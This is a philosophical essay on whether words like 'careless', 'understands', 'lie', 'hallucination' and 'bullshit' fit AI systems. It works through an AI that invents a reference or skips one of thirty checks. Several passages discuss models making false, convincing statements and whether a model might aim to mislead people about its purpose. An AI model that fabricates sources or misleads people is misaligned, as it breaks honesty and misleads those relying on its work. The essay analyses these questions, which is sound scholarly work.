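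Almost any word has open texture, meaning that we can imagine a case where it would be unclear whether the word applies. "Cat" has open texture, but the word works well because no cat has ever grown gigantic. The open texture of "careless" therefore means little by itself. A concept gap is more serious because the unclear case has actually occurred.

Shapiro and Roberts take an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. A mother used to be the woman who produced the egg, carried the child and, usually, brought it up. Nobody had to decide which of these roles made her the mother until technology allowed three women to share them. Blackburn thinks it is then fruitless to ask which is the "real" mother. People had assumed that the roles go together, and the word "mother" became hard to apply when they no longer did.

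Doctors faced a harder case in the 1950s, when mechanical ventilators began to keep patients' hearts beating after all brain activity had stopped. These patients seemed both dead and alive, because people had counted someone who could not breathe unaided as dead and someone with an obvious heartbeat as alive.

### Features that machines separate

On the *bundle account*, some evaluation concepts, such as "understands", "careless" and "dishonest", each rest on several features that usually occur together in a person. A machine may have some of these features without the rest, much as reproductive technology made it possible for a child's genetic mother and birth mother to be different women.

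| Word | What usually goes together in a person | What a language model may have alone |
|---|---|---|
| Understands | explaining a thing, using it, noticing when others misuse it | a correct explanation |
| Careless | being able to check, knowing one should, not doing it, taking more trouble after a complaint | a tool for checking that it did not use |
| Dishonest | saying something false, knowing it is false, wanting to be believed | a false and convincing statement |

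Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, similarly treats understanding as an ability tied to others, such as responding, deliberating and caring. His watch reminds him every hour to stand up, but it can't detect when he is ill and ought to stay in bed, so he does not credit it with understanding. He adds that a written test usually stands in for something more practical. If someone says that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands but can find neither on a map, we wouldn't say they know where Amsterdam is.

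The list of features has to stay fairly short. Adding "does it by the human method" would rule out machine understanding by definition. Millière and Rathkopf criticise this dismissal of non-human mechanisms.

People can also have some of the features without the others. A swimming coach in a wheelchair may understand the butterfly stroke better than any of her pupils, and a man with severe amnesia can be careless without ever learning from a complaint. Nobody finds these cases very puzzling, probably because these people still have so many of the other features. The bundle account therefore needs a stronger claim than that machines lack a feature, namely that they lack the ones speakers rely on, in combinations speakers have not met before.

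### The argument for a gap

The two officials' disagreement supports a concept gap only with some further assumptions.

1. The research assistant and the AI system did the same task.
2. The officials agree on the facts about how each mistake happened.
3. Competent users of "careless" still disagree, or hesitate, about whether the system was careless.
4. If the rules for using the word settled the case, competent users who agreed about the task and the facts would agree about the word.
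5. So the rules do not settle the case.

A critic of premise 1 will say that the assistant had to do more than write a summary, because by handing it in she also vouched for the references, and nobody expects a chatbot to vouch for anything. This objection is strong if the system is a free chatbot, but weaker if the ministry bought it on condition that it look up every article before citing it.

The problem with premise 2 is that the officials may agree on what the records contain and still lack a fact that matters, such as whether anything inside the system registered that the article didn't exist. Ben-Yami (2025) complains that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. People hesitate both when a concept's meaning is unclear and when they lack a fact. In 2011 physicists measured particles called neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light,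 and many did not know what to say. The cause was a badly attached cable, so they did not need a new concept of speed.

Many philosophers think that when it is unclear whether some words apply, the reason is usually ignorance rather than a gap in the concept. On the view associated with Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, "gold" refers to whatever real kind of stuff the familiar samples belong to, and scientists can discover whether a new sample belongs to it. If understanding is a real kind of process, research on the inner workings of language models might settle whether they have it. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this view, but they point out that people also classify things for purposes other than science, as when cooks group tomatoes with lettuce even though biologists group them with oranges.

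The appeal to hidden facts seems weak for "careless", and the two officials can test it by asking themselves what discovery about the system would change their minds. If neither can think of one, more research is unlikely to end the disagreement.

The bluntest reply to Premise 3 is that "careless" does not apply to a thing that cannot take care. A falling roof tile isn't careless, and anyone who calls it careless is misusing the word or joking. On this view there is no gap, because the rules for using the word clearly exclude such things.

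The reply is right about roof tiles, and about an AI system that has no way to check a reference. But it assumes that the system can't take care, which is disputed for some systems. Suppose a system can search the library database, but looks up only 29 of its 30 references and lets the last one through. When told to be more careful, it looks up all 30 the next time, which a tile can't do. The system may still lack any concern about getting things right, and the officials have never had to decide whether checking without that concern counts as taking care.

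People can lack a word for something even when an existing word still works as it always did and clearly doesn't apply. When astronomers discovered objects orbiting other stars, the established definition said that planets orbit the sun, so the new objects clearly weren't planets, but they still needed a name. Similarly, an official who accepts that an AI system was neither careful nor careless may want another term for grading a system that skips a check it could have made.

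Competent speakers can also disagree when no rule is missing, which is a problem for premise 4. Stokhof notes that people say someone understands a thing well *for* a four-year-old or *for* a layman. If one official compares the AI system with a hydrologist and the other compares it with a new graduate, they can disagree about whether it understands flood defences and both be right. They can resolve the disagreement by saying whom they are comparing it with. "Careless" also depends somewhat on the comparison, since people expect more care from a pharmacist than from a florist.

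The argument therefore proves that the concepts have a gap only after the officials have ruled out a different task, a missing fact, a misused word and a different comparison. They might well be able to rule these out for the system that skipped its thirtieth check.

### Error, lie, "hallucination" or bullshit

If the bundle account is right, the words for a machine's invented source should cause trouble when they depend on features that the machine separates. "Error" depends on none of them. A reference to an article that doesn't exist is an error no matter who supplied it or why, and nobody disputes this, as the account predicts.

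Calling something a lie requires much more. In the usual philosophical definition, liars say something they believe to be false and intend the hearer to believe it. The human assistant lied if she made the article up to fill a hole in her summary. If a language model has no beliefs or intentions, it did not lie. If it has something close enough to both, it may have lied, depending on what it registered about the article. The concept has no gap, because the same definition applies to both and the dispute is about whether the model meets it.

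A person who hallucinates seems to perceive something that isn't there, but a language model doesn't perceive anything when it writes a reference. In 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater objected to using the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements. They argued that the word suggests something unusual has gone wrong, although the model produces false references by the same process as true ones. They also thought it encourages people to try the wrong fix, giving the model better information.

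Their first complaint is fair, though one could reply that borrowed words often lose their old associations, as "mouse" has in computing. Their complaint about cures is weaker now. They wrote that attempts to connect chatbots to reliable sources had failed, but Queen and Zou have since found that some recent models rarely fabricate a citation, so the word did not prevent improvement, whatever the cause.

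Hicks, Humphries and Slater preferred "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's liar cares about the truth because he wants to hide it, while his bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, like a student who talks about a book he hasn't read. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt on what such a person hides: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." The student wants the class to think he is reporting what he read.

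A language model may have no wish to deceive anyone about what it is doing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore distinguish *hard* bullshit, which requires the intention to mislead people about one's purpose, from *soft* bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They are more confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, but they think it may also produce the hard kind, since its developers designed it to sound like someone with something to say.

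1. Either a language model has intentions or it has none.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to say what is true.
3. If it has some, they are to produce convincing text, not true text.
4. So in either case it is indifferent to the truth of what it says.
5. Anything that makes statements with indifference to their truth is producing soft bullshit.
6. So a language model produces soft bullshit.

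*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that the charge misapplies Frankfurt's concept to a system that is not an agent. This is the roof-tile objection again. The student could care about the truth but doesn't, whereas a thing without intentions is indifferent only in the way a stone is. Hicks, Humphries and Slater agree that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter, but answer that a rock, unlike ChatGPT, doesn't produce text that looks like statements of fact. This difference doesn't show that lacking intentions is the same as the student's indifference. If a model has no intentions, it is also doubtful whether it states anything, just as the wind doesn't tell anyone to be quiet when it makes a "shh" sound in the trees.

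Premise 3 has become doubtful for a different reason. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a model could get its aims from training, much as breeding gave sheepdogs a purpose. Developers now train for more than plausible text. They also reward reasoning models for verifiably correct answers in formal subjects, as Millière and Rathkopf describe. If training gives a model aims, correctness is presumably one of these models' aims, at least in mathematics. The premise is safer for coastal engineering references, which a program can't check so easily.

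The word "bullshit" is also not very useful to an official who has to decide what to check in a summary. On this account, a model produces bullshit even when it is right, so the official can't use the word to identify which references are false.

One definition avoids most of these objections by leaving out the state of mind. Under this definition, a system bullshits if it answers a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true. This excludes the wind and needs no theory of machine intentions. It also allows for a system to stop bullshitting. In October 2023, a user asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. Its answer included a summer's day, a garden party and a good-natured smile. A month later, it answered the same question by saying that there was no record of such an event. If it had begun to check its answers in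 between, then by this definition it had stopped bullshitting, at least on that subject.

The four words support only part of the bundle account. A machine may have some of the features that "lie" depends on without the others, yet the word leaves no gap, because people had already decided that belief and intention are both essential. They had not decided which features are essential to "bullshit", even when applying the word to one another. Frankfurt counted advertisers among the clearest examples, although most advertisers deceive nobody about their aims, so the dispute over hard and soft bullshit could have started without machines. A machine that has only some of a concept's features therefore creates a gap only when speakers have never settled which features matter.

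### Turning a gap into a task difference

An official who wants to remove the gap can describe the task differently. If the task was to write a summary that an official can rely on, the human assistant and the AI system did the same task, and it is unclear whether "careless" fits the system. But if the assistant had to write the summary and vouch for it, while the system only had to produce the text, their tasks differed. "Careless" fits someone who neglects a duty to check, and the system had no such duty, so the word does not fit it.

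Redescribing a task can also make two seemingly different tasks the same. A friend's letter of condolence and a machine's seem to be different tasks, because only the friend can express grief for the dead man. If both are described as writing something that comforts the widow, the task is the same. The question is then whether the machine has "offered condolences", which looks like a question about a concept.

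If a verdict depends on some feature of the performer, an assessor can almost always put that feature into either the description of the task or the conditions for using the evaluative word, without changing the verdict. A critic could conclude that concept gaps and task differences are the same thing.

Stokhof might not see such a gap as much of a problem. He points out that performing the same action doesn't necessarily mean taking part in the same activity. A cheetah runs faster than any sprinter, but no sprinter regards it as a competitor, because people have no practice of racing cheetahs. He thinks whether a machine understands will depend on whether people come to accept it in their practices, and that the existing meaning of "understand" doesn't settle this in advance. If they accept it, the task and the concept will probably change together.

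The two explanations still predict different results, provided that someone fixes the description of the task before hearing any verdicts. One way to test them is to leave the person out of the comparison. Suppose 100 officials read only about the AI system that checked 29 references and skipped the thirtieth, together with its exact instructions. If the trouble was a difference between tasks, most of them should now agree, since they all know what the task was. For example, 90 might say the system wasn't careless because nobody had told it to check. If the concept has a gap, they may still split, with 45 saying the system was careless, 40 saying it wasn't and 15 unable to decide.

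A split among the officials could also come from the other causes that the argument has to exclude. It would help to offer them a convention, such as "call a performer careless if it had a tool for checking and did not use it". If they accept it as a convenient rule and the split disappears, they have filled a gap in the concept, because they have learned nothing new about the system or its task. If many refuse because that is not what "careless" means, they believe the old rules already give an answer.

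Changing the conditions should have the opposite effect. If the ministry required both the assistant and the system's supplier to certify every reference, then under the convergence test, verdicts that differed because of the duty to check should move closer together. A real gap would remain, because a certificate doesn't show whether a machine can take care.

### Four cases

None of the five explanations fits every case of diverging verdicts. The table gives the main one for each of four examples.

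| Case | Verdict on the person | Verdict on the machine | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source, with a database to hand | careless | "hallucinated" | gap in the concept |
| Miscounted letters | probably poor at mathematics | may be good at mathematics | different evidence |
| Letter of condolence | offered condolences | did not | different tasks |
| Turning car hits a motorbike | fine the driver | suspend the fleet | different consequences |

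The diagnosis of the invented source depends on whether the AI system had a database. Without one, it could not have checked the source, so "not careless" is an adequate answer. Once the human assistant and the system have the same tools, the same instructions and one reader each, the tasks and the consequences no longer differ much. The officials can decide how far to trust the other references by looking at the assistant's and the system's records, without settling whether "careless" applies.

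We don't need a new concept to evaluate a model that can write proofs but miscounts the letters in a word. "Good at mathematics" means the same thing for people and machines, but a miscount is much stronger evidence against a person's ability than against a machine's. The test therefore lacks measurement invariance, meaning that the same result doesn't indicate the same ability in both. Millière and Rathkopf ask whether a failure is caused by the parts of the system that explain its successes. A model receives words as tokens, which play little part in its proofs, so a miscount caused by tokens is weak evidence about its ability to write them. Tokens would not excuse a model that miscounted the cases in a proof.

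With the condolence letter, the difference is in what the writer has to do. Stokhof compares booking a table with consoling a friend. A restaurant holds the table whether a person or a program booked it, so the difference in how they did it hardly matters. Stokhof leaves open whether a machine's message and a silent embrace are the same kind of act. For condolences they do not seem to be, since the widow could object to a hired stranger's letter for the same reason she could object to the machine's.

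A driver and a driverless car may make the same bad turn across a motorbike's path. Taking the driver off the road protects people from her, but the car's software may make the same turn in every car of the fleet, which is a reason to take the whole fleet off the road. That reason no longer applies if investigators trace the crash to a dirty sensor on one car, and anyone who still wants the whole fleet off the road needs a different one.

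Prejudice isn't the main explanation for any of these, although it could contribute to all of them. Some of those who still want to ban the fleet may have no better reason than prejudice.

### Extending, splitting or replacing a word

Shapiro and Roberts think it is easy to deal with a case that a word wasn't made for. Speakers can decide whether the word applies, give it two senses, or coin new terms. All three remedies have drawbacks when people use the word to praise and blame.

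If "careless" were extended to any system that skips an available check, the official could use one word to compare the assistant and the machine directly. But the word would still imply blame. People reprimand a careless assistant because it tends to make her more careful, and because she deserves it. The effect of reprimanding a machine may not outlast the conversation, and while the ministry is blaming the machine, it may overlook the company that sold it. The official could avoid this by using "careless" without implying blame, but then calling the assistant careless would no longer blame her either.

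The ministry could instead split the word, so that a machine is careless in one sense and a person in another. Stokhof describes something like this when he says that calling a chatbot's ability "understanding language" amounts to "forking the concept". Splitting the word is the most honest remedy where a machine really has half of what the word means, but people may hear one sense and assume the other. If a company advertises a system that "understands" contracts, meaning that it summarises them accurately, customers may rely on it to notice a clause that would ruin them. Blackburn's example, "gestational mother", avoids this confusion by adding an adjective, but people tend to drop such adjectives in conversation.

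New terms can fill a gap without stretching the old ones. In 2006, astronomers tightened the definition of "planet" and introduced "dwarf planet" for bodies it now excluded, such as Pluto. Doctors likewise introduced the term "brain death". Precise terms can also help people see what to look for, since bias, hallucination and logical error each need a different check. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* describes teachers who treat these as separate risks and train students to question what AI produces.

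But separate words can also create a double standard. If we say that a person "fabricates" a reference but a machine "hallucinates" one, we judge them differently before looking at what happened. New terms are also hard to introduce. Stokhof asks of all such projects who will persuade people to use the better words, and how. "Hallucination" is still the usual term two years after Hicks, Humphries and Slater explained what was wrong with it.

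The philosophers of technology Hopster and Löhr have a more modest aim. They argue that when a technology disrupts a concept, people should mainly try to preserve the concept's functions. Calling someone "careless" in an office has at least three functions. It warns others to check the person's next piece of work, tells the person to take more trouble, and assigns blame. For the AI system, no single word has to serve all three. The ministry can warn its staff by publishing how often the system's references turn out to be false, send the false ones to the developer, and say in the contract who pays for the damage. It can also write "reference not checked" on both the assistant's summary and the machine's, since this is true of both, and keep "careless" for the assistant.
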